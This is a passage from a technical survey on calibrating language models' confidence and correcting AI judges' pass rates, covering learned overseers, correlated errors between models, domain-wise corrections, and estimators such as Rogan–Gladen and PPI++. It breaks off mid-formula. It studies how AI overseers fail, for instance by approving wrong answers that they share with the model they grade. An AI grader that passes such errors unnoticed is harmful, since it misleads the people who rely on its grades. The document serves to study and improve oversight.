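| Target's stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| The same after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and answer length combined | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, without an answer key | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

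Isotonic regression on the target's own confidence has the lowest ECE here, at 0.009, while Pinocchio's is more than ten times as large. But the corrected confidence is of little use for finding wrong answers, with an AUROC of only 0.644. About 53% of the answers are right, so assigning 53% confidence to every answer would also produce an ECE near zero, with a Brier score of about 0.249. Isotonic regression improves on that Brier score by less than 0.02. It corrected the target's severe overconfidence, but the stated confidence contained little information about which answers were right. Pinocchio has the lowest Brier score despite its calibration error because it separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

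#### How much comes from knowing the domain

Pinocchio's lead over these baselines comes partly from the tags. Removing both the model and benchmark tags lowered its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model tag lowered it to 0.850, so most of the drop came from hiding the benchmark.

Knowing which benchmark a question comes from helps predict whether the target answered it correctly, because accuracy ranges from 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, to 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Hayes and colleagues list the accuracy and number of test answers for each benchmark. These figures imply that a crude rule, which gives every answer its benchmark's average accuracy as its confidence, would have an AUROC of about 0.75 and a Brier score of about 0.20. Both results are slightly too favorable, since the averages come from the same answers used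 to score the rule. Even so, the rule needs only 20 numbers and would beat every baseline in the comparison, including all those based on the target's stated confidence. Each baseline used one correction for all benchmarks, so it could not use these differences in accuracy.

Unlike such a rule, Pinocchio can separate right from wrong answers within a benchmark. Its AUROC, calculated separately for each of the 20 benchmarks, averages 0.793. It ranges from 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated set that covers mathematics, coding and reasoning, to 0.557 on the questions with images in Humanity's Last Exam. On three benchmarks, covering chemistry, graduate-level science, and law and finance, Pinocchio gave between 17% and 22% of the wrong answers a probability above 80% of being correct.

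A further test held question difficulty fixed by comparing answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some of the models used in training got right and others got wrong. A predictor that used only the question would give every answer to it the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. Pinocchio reached 0.726 within questions. Adding or deleting phrases such as "I think" changed its overall AUROC by less than 0.02, so it wasn't relying only on hedging.

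#### Models it had never seen

Hayes and colleagues also ran Pinocchio, without the model tag, on thirteen models absent from its training. AUROC averaged 0.814 and ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AUROC was 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which was released after training ended.

This transfer depended on having weaker models in the training data. An earlier version trained only on the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven of the unseen ones, no better than the best baseline in the table above. Adding responses from three weaker models raised the average to 0.814. This increased both the amount and the variety of the data, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Still, an overseer trained only on the latest models' mistakes may be poor at recognising other models' mistakes.

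As with TriviaQA, the ranking transferred better than the probabilities. On four of the unseen models, all open, the pooled ECE was 0.259. Platt scaling on 100 graded answers per model reduced it to 0.076, and isotonic regression to 0.058.

### A domain the overseer has never seen

A harder and more relevant test of correction by domain uses a subject missing from the overseer's training. Hayes and colleagues ran four such tests, each leaving out one whole domain. The pooled ECE on the missing domains was 0.271, nearly as bad as that of the targets' own stated confidence in the main test. Platt scaling on about 100 graded answers from the new domain cut it to 0.050. Isotonic regression, which usually needs more data, cut it to 0.080.

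Platt scaling could not restore the lost discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Hayes and colleagues report that AUROC was lower on missing domains than on unseen models, though they give no figure. A hundred labels can therefore make an overseer's average confidence in a new subject about right while it remains worse at picking out the wrong answers.

In another experiment, they left out five benchmarks at a time and found practically no loss, with AUROC averaging 0.875 on the missing benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because 18 of the 20 benchmarks still had at least one other from the same domain in training. When MathVerse was missing, for example, the overseer could still learn from three other sets of mathematics problems. A new test in a familiar subject is much easier than a new subject, so anyone who claims that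 an overseer "generalises" should specify which they mean.

An overseer could not publish a readable rule for Pinocchio's judgments, because they depend on billions of network weights. The overseer could publish the Platt correction fitted to Pinocchio's scores in a new domain, which is just two numbers, but that correction would describe Pinocchio's bias in the domain, not the target model's.

### Where the labels come from

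All these overseers learned from answers graded at least partly by a model. Xiao and colleagues used a judge model that could see the true answer. Hayes and colleagues graded 15 benchmarks by matching answers to a key and had GPT-5-mini grade the other five against written rubrics. An audit found problems in only 18 of 12,972 labels (0.14%), but GPT-5-mini was also one of the seven target models, so it graded some of its own answers, and the audit gives no separate error rate for those.

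The rubrics probably matter a great deal. When GPT-5-mini judged answers without a reference, its AUROC was 0.532, barely better than chance. In ordinary use there is often no key or rubric, so an AI grader must rely on its own knowledge and will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

Such shared mistakes are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

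Suppose a target gives 80% confidence to each of 100 law answers, of which 65 are right. A grader without an answer key gets 85 of the same questions right. Its 15 errors fall on 5 questions that the target got right and 10 that the target got wrong. It rejects the target's answers to the first 5. On 6 of the other 10, its wrong answer matches the target's, so it marks the target's answer right. The grader therefore labels 65 − 5 + 6 = 66 answers as right.

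Although 11 of the 100 labels are wrong, they would barely affect a simple rule for the domain, since "read 80% as 66%" is almost correct. But the 6 wrong answers that passed are ones that both models accept as correct, so an overseer trained to recognise individual errors would learn to trust answers like these. Testing it on more labels from the same grader would not reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same mistakes.

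The two kinds of grading error need not cancel this closely. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. They recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against true answers. A correction that an overseer learns from one grader's labels may therefore not hold with another's.

#### Would a different kind of grader help?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

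κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. They had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, without a key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this remained true after controlling for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had a key, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

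The obvious remedy is to choose a grader from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a set of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the fraction that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The experiment covered 15 open models from five families and used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

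By this formula, if both models wrongly accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that a more knowledgeable predictor helps more than one with a particular relationship to the target. However, Gorbett and colleagues studied models judging the same fixed claims, and note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges what another has written.

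Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because both have accepted the false one. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on in their written verdicts was false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses every case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it finds the fewest errors in models trained to be consistent.

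Using labels, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find the false claims among those both models accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. So even a detector built to find shared errors needs correct answers from the domain where it will be used.

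## Experiments: corrections fitted domain by domain

A correction fitted to one domain keeps the target model's stated confidence and adjusts it with a rule that people could read, whereas an overseer like Pinocchio replaces that confidence with a judgment too complex to publish. Separate corrections for each domain are worthwhile only if they do better than a single correction fitted to all domains at once, which already removes any overall bias.

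### Early experiments, from 2024

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, observed that the open model LLaMA-65B had a lower calibration error over all 57 MMLU subjects combined than in most of the subjects taken separately, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Fitting a separate correction for each subject would require labelled answers in each, so they trained a second language model, LLaMA-7B, to infer the correction from 20 unlabelled questions. The first few questions in a user's session often reveal the subject, and the second model has learned how reliable LLaMA-65B is on that subject.

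The training data consisted of 20,000 random mixtures of subjects, such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology. The small model received 20 questions from each mixture and learned to predict the target's precision at ten confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of answers above a threshold that are right. Subtracting the counts above a higher threshold from those above a lower one gives the accuracy of the answers in between. Suppose 100 answers have confidence above 70%, and 80 of them are right. If 60 of the 100 have confidence above 90%, and 54 of those are right, then the other 40 include 26 right answers, an accuracy of 65%.

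The main test was to pick a threshold above which at least 90% of the answers in a new mixture would be right. Success is the share of mixtures where this held, and recall is the share of right answers above the threshold.

| Source of the precision curve | PaLM 2-Large: success | Recall | LLaMA-65B: success | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training questions pooled | 64% | 88% | 59% | 51% |
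| Average of the subjects' curves | 78% | 84% | 80% | 41% |
| The 20 questions, with labels | 47% | 86% | 40% | 48% |
| Few-shot recalibrator | 85% | 80% | 89% | 39% |
| True curve of the mixture | 100% | 85% | 100% | 51% |

The recalibrator beat a curve drawn from 20 labelled answers by a wide margin, so what it had learned about the subjects was more useful than the labels. Its lead over averaging the subjects' curves was smaller, and came partly from training that penalised overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates. With equal penalties, success on PaLM 2-Large fell from 85% to 68%. When the goal was 95% precision, averaging did as well on that model (78% against 77%).

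The recalibrator only modestly reduced expected calibration error (ECE), a measure that does not reward caution. It lowered PaLM 2-Large's average ECE from 0.063 to 0.053, about a fifth of the possible improvement, since the true curves would have lowered it to 0.009. For LLaMA-65B, it lowered ECE from 0.109 to 0.074, almost two fifths of the way to the 0.016 that the true curves would have given. In 38% of the mixtures, PaLM 2-Large's original confidence was better calibrated than the corrected version.

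Li and colleagues also tested domains that were absent from training, using XNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. XNLI covers ten genres in 15 languages. They counted each of the 150 combinations as a domain and held out ten. At the 90% goal, the recalibrator succeeded in 74% of mixtures of the held-out domains, and averaging succeeded in 63%. But every genre was still in the training data in at least five languages, so the test was closer to a new benchmark in a familiar subject than to a new subject.

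#### How much the groups added

The same year, Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to the confidence of four open models on six sets of questions. They grouped the questions by clustering their embeddings (numerical representations) and compared the results with those of single maps that ignored the groups.

Most of the improvement came from fitting a single map to all questions. On MMLU, the models' average Brier score fell from 0.305 to 0.228 with a single two-parameter map, and to 0.225 with the best version of multicalibration. Across the six sets, that version beat the better of two single maps by at most 0.0034, and it brought no improvement on two of them. The original greedy multicalibration algorithm overfitted and scored 0.252 on MMLU, worse than the single map.

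A much simpler method did about as well as full multicalibration. It fits one shift per group and adds up the shifts of all the groups an answer belongs to. It scored 0.224 on MMLU. It does not guarantee calibration at every confidence level within a group, but the shifts can be applied in any order, so they would be easier to publish than the greedy algorithm's sequence of steps.

Detommaso and colleagues also had language models sort the MMLU questions into topics, then measured calibration on the true topics. Averaged over 16 topics, the squared calibration error was 0.091 before correction, 0.027 after the single two-number map and 0.023 after multicalibration. In law, it fell from 0.126 to 0.0096 with the single map and 0.0085 with multicalibration. These models evidently erred in much the same way in most subjects, so separate corrections added little.

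### Topics and traits of the written reasoning

In experiments published in October 2026, Fedorova and colleagues found a clearer benefit from grouping by topic, and usually a larger one from grouping by how the model had reasoned. The target, Qwen3-8B, wrote out a chain of thought before answering each question from four benchmarks. In a separate call, the same model judged whether each answer was true or false, and the relative probabilities of those two words gave the initial confidence.

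The researchers formed between 27 and 42 topic groups per benchmark by clustering embeddings of the questions. Gemma 4 31B formed the reasoning groups by answering ten yes-or-no questions about each chain of thought. It saw only the reasoning, not the question, the final answer or the grade. It found expressions of uncertainty in 7,723 of the 14,609 test cases and explicit statements of high confidence in only 420.

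The table gives Brier scores on questions held out from fitting. PopQA and TriviaQA consist of questions with short factual answers. The model got 21% of PopQA right, compared with 83% of MMLU.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One map for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
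| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

As in the earlier work, a single map produced most of the improvement. Topic groups lowered the remaining Brier score by 7% to 23%. On the first three benchmarks, however, topics added almost nothing once the correction used the reasoning groups. The differences were 0.001 or 0.002, smaller than the standard errors of about 0.004.

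PopQA is the exception. With reasoning groups alone, the squared calibration error in its worst topic was 0.192, or a typical gap of 44 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Topic groups reduced it to 0.090, or 30 points. Someone who needs reliable confidence in a particular subject therefore still has a reason to list it as a group.

Adding reasoning groups to topics barely changed average calibration within topics. On MMLU, the average squared error was 0.008 with topics alone and 0.010 with both. The lower Brier scores must therefore come mainly from better discrimination, meaning that the corrected scores better separated right answers from wrong ones within a topic.

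The model that labels the reasoning can be weaker than the target. With Qwen3-4B, which is half the target's size, as the labeller, adding reasoning groups still lowered the Brier score on all four benchmarks, though only from 0.127 to 0.124 on MMLU. Groups based on simple text statistics (the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps" and "however") gave about 60% of Gemma's improvement over topics on the first three benchmarks and a fifth on PopQA.

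Fedorova and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time with predictions of whether human raters had marked a response as unsafe. Topic groups gave a Brier score of 0.107. Adding the ten reasoning questions and five new ones about safety lowered it to 0.102, but the squared calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106.

### What a one-line rule leaves out

The computer-security results show the limits of a rule such as "overconfident in domain D". Answers with a corrected confidence of about 76% were right 75% of the time, but they included one group with 50% accuracy and another with 91%. A rule for the whole domain could only change 76% to 75%, which would lower the Brier score on these answers by 0.0002. Using each group's accuracy as its confidence would lower the score from about 0.19 to 0.15. The improvement would probably be smaller on new answers, because these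 group accuracies come from the same answers being scored.

A person who double-checks every answer rated below 70% would check none of these answers under the domain rule, but under the finer correction would check the 34 or so that are right only half the time.

The domain rule "Computer security: no correction needed at 76%" is still correct about the average. But a rule that passes a careful audit of the average may be a poor guide to individual answers, so the evidence for a published rule should include the Brier score or AUROC within the domain as well as the size of the bias.

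A rule could instead be based on a trait of the reasoning. Fedorova and colleagues plotted results for six MMLU topics. In all six, among answers with initial confidence above 90%, the single map left confidence too high where the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low where it did not. "If the reasoning expresses uncertainty, lower the confidence" is as easy to read as a rule about law, and its correction was in the right direction for all six topics. However, applying it requires access to the chain of thought, which many commercial models don't reveal in full.

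### From corrected numbers to hedged wording

Many answers state no probability at all, and readers judge confidence from the wording. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a layer that corrects a probability and then rewrites the answer to sound that confident. In its most successful form, it works as follows:

1. Sample 20 answers to the question, group them by meaning and take the share in the largest group as the confidence.
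2. Correct this number with Platt scaling, fitted to the first 30% of the benchmark.
3. Look up five hedging phrases that convey about the same confidence.
4. Have a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrite the answer using those phrases as a guide.

Three small language models rated how confident each phrase sounds, and later rated the rewritten answers. The test of the rewritten answers involved no people, but the models are a reasonable substitute for readers because their ratings of other sentences had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings.

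The table shows results averaged over five open models, measured with a variant of ECE that allows for differences between raters. The questions in SQuAD 2.0 are about a given passage, and those in TruthfulQA are based on popular misconceptions.

| Wording | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.206 | 0.316 | 0.369 |
| Model told to hedge when unsure | 0.180 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
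| Rewritten from the corrected confidence | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.203 |

Telling the models to hedge barely helped, while rewriting removed 45% to 59% of the error. Much of the remaining error comes from the wording step. The corrected numbers had an average error of 0.060 before the rewriting, compared with 0.146 for the finished sentences.

Perceived confidence also distinguished correct from incorrect answers better after rewriting, with AUROC on MMLU rising from 0.513 to 0.636. Platt scaling preserves order, so the extra information came from agreement among the 20 samples. When Yeh and colleagues started instead from the confidence conveyed by the original wording, AUROC reached only 0.533.

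#### Using another domain's correction

Yeh and colleagues treated each whole benchmark as a domain and also applied the correction fitted on each benchmark to the others. The models were overconfident on all three benchmarks, which largely explains the results.

| Correction fitted on | Overconfidence there | Error removed on SQuAD 2.0 | Error removed on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18 points | 31% | 34% |
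| SQuAD 2.0 | 33 points | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 33 points | 57% | 45% |

SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA differ greatly in subject matter, but the models were equally overconfident on both, and the two corrections were almost interchangeable. The correction fitted on MMLU was too small for either. On TruthfulQA, the correction from SQuAD 2.0 did slightly better than TruthfulQA's own, though the gap is about as large as the variation between models. Results for tests on MMLU are hard to compare because the published percentages and absolute reductions imply starting errors that range from about 0.18 to 0.33.

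A correction fitted in one domain reduces the error in another if it has the right direction and is less than twice the size needed. If confidence is too high by *d* and the layer lowers it by *c*, the squared error changes from *d*² to (*d* − *c*)², which is smaller whenever *c* lies between 0 and 2*d*. For example, lowering MMLU confidence by 33 points when it needs to fall by 18 would leave it 15 points too low, which is still slightly better than no correction. If a model is overconfident in one domain and underconfident in the other, a correction borrowed from the other domain always increases the error.

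### Ways of defining a domain

The studies define domains differently, and the definition determines what an overseer must know before it can correct a new answer. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, repeatedly split the space of embeddings into cells and fitted a calibration map to each. They report calibration within cells 10% to 40% better than with other methods.

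| Study | What counts as a domain | How a new answer gets its correction |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A mixture of named subjects | From 20 unlabelled questions of the same kind |
| Detommaso and colleagues | A cluster of questions, or a topic chosen by a language model | From all the groups it belongs to |
| Manggala and colleagues | A cell of similar questions and answers | From its cell, or from a general map if it lies outside every cell |
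| Fedorova and colleagues | A cluster of questions, plus traits of the reasoning | From all the groups it belongs to |
| Yeh and colleagues | A whole benchmark | From the benchmark, which the user must know |

Rules for named subjects are easy to read, but ordinary questions arrive without a subject label. Grouping questions by their embeddings removes the need for labels, but the resulting clusters have no names. Fedorova and colleagues called one MMLU cluster "chemistry", and it contained 62 of 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of 31 college ones. That cluster matches its name well, but others combined several related subjects, and 38% of questions belonged to more than one cluster. To let others apply a rule for "chemistry" exactly, an overseer would have to publish the embedding model and the cluster's boundaries along with the correction.

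If questions arrive in batches of the same kind, a handful of examples removes the need for both names and clusters. *Thermometer* (2024) uses a similar idea: an auxiliary model predicts a temperature from each example in a task, and the average becomes the temperature for the whole task. Either method has much less information when it receives a single question from an unknown user.

Choosing the groups is difficult in practice. *MCGrad* (2025) lists this as one obstacle to using multicalibration in large commercial systems, along with the risk that overfitting makes predictions worse. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects an AI judge's confidence using an internal representation of each comparison. This representation may capture groups that share a bias even if no one has named them. Explicitly naming a known group can further reduce the error that remains for that group.

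#### When an answer goes to the wrong domain

In the law and geography example, sending an answer to the wrong domain doubles its original error, which raises the squared error from 0.0225 to 0.09. If the overseer sends one answer in four to the wrong domain, the average squared error is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, the same as with no correction.

This assumes maps fitted to correctly sorted questions. Fitting them to the overseer's own sorting is safer. With the same error rate, the answers it classifies as law would be three quarters law and one quarter geography, and 72.5% of them would be correct. The layer would then correct 80% to 72.5%. The improvement in Brier score shrinks from 0.0225 to 0.0056, but the correction no longer does harm on average. Whoever publishes the rule would have to specify that it applies to questions the overseer classifies as law.

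Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, proved a limit on the damage in the true domain. Their work concerns classifiers that guess people's membership of demographic groups, but the mathematics is the same:

error in the true group ≤ error in the guessed group + min(*e*, √(*B* · *e*)).

Here *e* is the share of all inputs that the classifier misplaces, *B* is the Brier score, and each error is the group's ECE multiplied by its share of all inputs.

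Suppose law makes up 10% of questions and the overseer assigns 2% of all questions to the wrong domain. Even with perfect calibration on the questions it labels as law, the ECE on the true law questions could reach 20 points, which is the 2% divided by law's 10% share. In this worst case, the overseer misses a fifth of the law questions, and the layer gives them nearly 100% confidence when all the answers are wrong. If law made up half of the questions, the limit would be 4 points. A classifier can therefore seem accurate overall but be too inaccurate for a rare domain.

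Some questions belong to none of the known domains. To test such cases, Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one benchmark and applied them to another, assigning each new question to every old topic it matched closely enough. In three of the twelve pairings, the topic corrections were worse than no correction. Corrections fitted on MMLU worsened the Brier score on PopQA from 0.382 to 0.468, because most answers are right on MMLU but wrong on PopQA. Adding reasoning groups improved the result in all twelve pairings and left only one worse than no correction.

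A general map, which Manggala and colleagues propose for unfamiliar questions, would not have helped much here. The single map fitted on all of MMLU scored 0.464 on PopQA, so keeping the original confidence would have been better than applying either correction.

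## Correcting the average grades an AI judge gives

Evaluators often need only the average of an AI judge's grades, such as the share of a model's answers that the judge passes. They can correct that average without identifying which grades are wrong. The judge is again the target model, and the model it grades is the judged model.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

A judge fails some good answers and passes some bad ones. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad answers it fails. If a fraction θ of the answers are good, the judge passes a fraction

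*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀),

where the first term counts good answers and the second counts bad ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the bias with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.7. Its pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6θ, where θ is the true share of correct answers. A model that is right 30% of the time gets a pass rate of 48%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 87%. Wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers cancel out only when 75% of the answers are correct.

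Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge that does better than guessing, so J must be above zero.

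Suppose this judge passes 70% of a model's answers. The corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 66.7%. Suppose it also passes 70% of a second model's answers, but its specificity on that model is only 0.5, perhaps because that model's mistakes are more plausible. The second model's true rate is then (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4 = 50%.

| Per 1,000 answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 667 | 500 |
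| Good answers passed | 600 | 450 |
| Bad answers passed | 100 | 250 |
| Total passed | 700 | 700 |

An evaluator who reused the first correction for the second model would report 66.7% again. That is 17 points too high, and it would make the two models look equally good.

The method extends to grades with more than two levels. The evaluator then needs to know how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve each of the others. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favours the middle of a six-point scale for reviewing papers. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to 312 on average, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265. A six-point scale has 30 error rates to estimate, compared with two for pass or fail, so the correction needs many more labels.

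### The cost of estimating the error rates

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that humans have also graded. With *n* judge grades, *m*₁ labelled good answers and *m*₀ labelled bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J².

For the first model above, the Rogan–Gladen correction with 1,000 judge grades and 200 random human labels has a margin of error of 9.6 points at 95% confidence. Unlimited judge grades would reduce it only to 8.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. With this judge, the correction is therefore worse than averaging the 200 human labels alone, which would give a margin of 6.5 points.

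Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge becomes worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and the true rate must also fall in a middle range, which is 17% to 83% when both are 0.9. None of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

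Correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their Chatbot Arena win rates, using a random 10% of the human votes to fit the correction, and repeated this 100 times. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw rates never gave the right order, while the corrected rates did so 37 times. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates gave the right order 86 times and the corrected rates only 46, because the estimated error rates were noisy. When 40% of the votes were used to fit the correction, the corrected rates were right 75 times and the raw rates 61.

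### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human average + λ · (judge's average on all other answers − judge's average on the labelled answers).

Suppose humans pass 66% of 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge passes 72% of the same answers and 70% of 10,000 others. The labelled answers were apparently a little better than usual, so the human average needs to come down. The correction is the judge's 2-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 64%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. It can ignore the judge by setting λ to 0, so with enough data it should never do worse than the human labels alone.

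Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for pass-or-fail grades and large samples, PPI++ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last. Their formulas give these margins for the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a true rate of 66.7%, 200 random human labels and unlimited judge grades:

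| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.5 points |
| PPI | 5.6 points |
| PPI++ | 5.1 points |

Rogan–Gladen does badly because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and makes no direct use of the share of labelled answers that the humans passed. PPI++ uses both, and combining the judge's grades with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 320 human labels would give alone.

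The gap widens as the judge gets worse. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. The researchers also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is wide enough to exclude very little. Each estimate used only 41 to 49 human labels, but by the usual formula those labels alone would give widths of at most 0.24 to 0.26, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

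#### A separate weight for each domain

A judge may be reliable in one domain and nearly useless in another, in which case no single λ suits both. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the answers into groups (strata), applies PPI++ with a separate λ in each, and averages the results, weighted by each group's share of all answers.

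This also removes a source of noise. If the judge overrates law answers and underrates geography answers, a labelled sample that happens to contain too many law answers makes an ordinary PPI correction lower the average grade too much. Fixing the number of labels in each domain prevents that. Fisch and colleagues proved that, when each group's share of the labels matches its share of the answers, the large-sample variance is never higher than without groups. It is lower unless the human average and the judge's average are both the same in every group.

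Evaluators can narrow the interval further by collecting more human labels in groups where the judge is less reliable. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its share of answers times the standard deviation of the difference between the human grade and λ times the judge's grade. On one set of summaries, 300 human labels allocated this way gave an interval as narrow as 600 labels did without a judge. But that test grouped the summaries into ten bands by the judge's own scores, not by subject, so it doesn't show how many labels grouping by subject would save.

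Some evaluators need an estimate for every domain but have only a few labels in each. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, point out that averaging the gap between human and judge grades over all domains biases the individual estimates if the gaps differ. For each domain, their method learns the general relationship between judge scores and human grades from the other domains, then uses the domain's own labels to remove any remaining bias. They proved that, in large samples, this method beats PPI++ only if that relationship is curved. A pass-or-fail grade has only two values, which always lie on a straight line, so borrowing from other domains offers no large-sample gain for such grades.

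### Reusing a correction for another model

PPI needs labelled answers that resemble the ones it will be applied to. Suppose 50% of the labelled answers are good but 80% of the new ones are. The example judge passes 60% of the first set and 78% of the second, so PPI estimates 50 + 18 = 68%, which is 12 points too low. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 80%, which is correct. Sensitivity depends only on good answers and specificity only on bad ones, so a change in the share of good answers doesn't affect them.

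This makes it attractive to label one model's answers once and reuse the correction for every later model. Doing so assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good, not on which model wrote it. Lee and colleagues make this assumption and acknowledge that differences in length or style could break it. Kim and colleagues give another reason to doubt it. They found that judges underrate stronger models, which suggests that a judge's sensitivity is lower for those models.

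In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when the assumption fails, especially in comparisons between two models. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference in their pass rates is J times the true difference, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) also shows. A true gap of 5 points appears as 3 points when J is 0.6 and as half a point when J is 0.1. Dividing the measured gap by J recovers the true gap but also magnifies any mistake by the same factor.

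Suppose an evaluator measures the error rates on model B and uses them to correct model A. The estimate for A is then off by

[θ · Δ*q*₁ − (1 − θ) · Δ*q*₀] / J,

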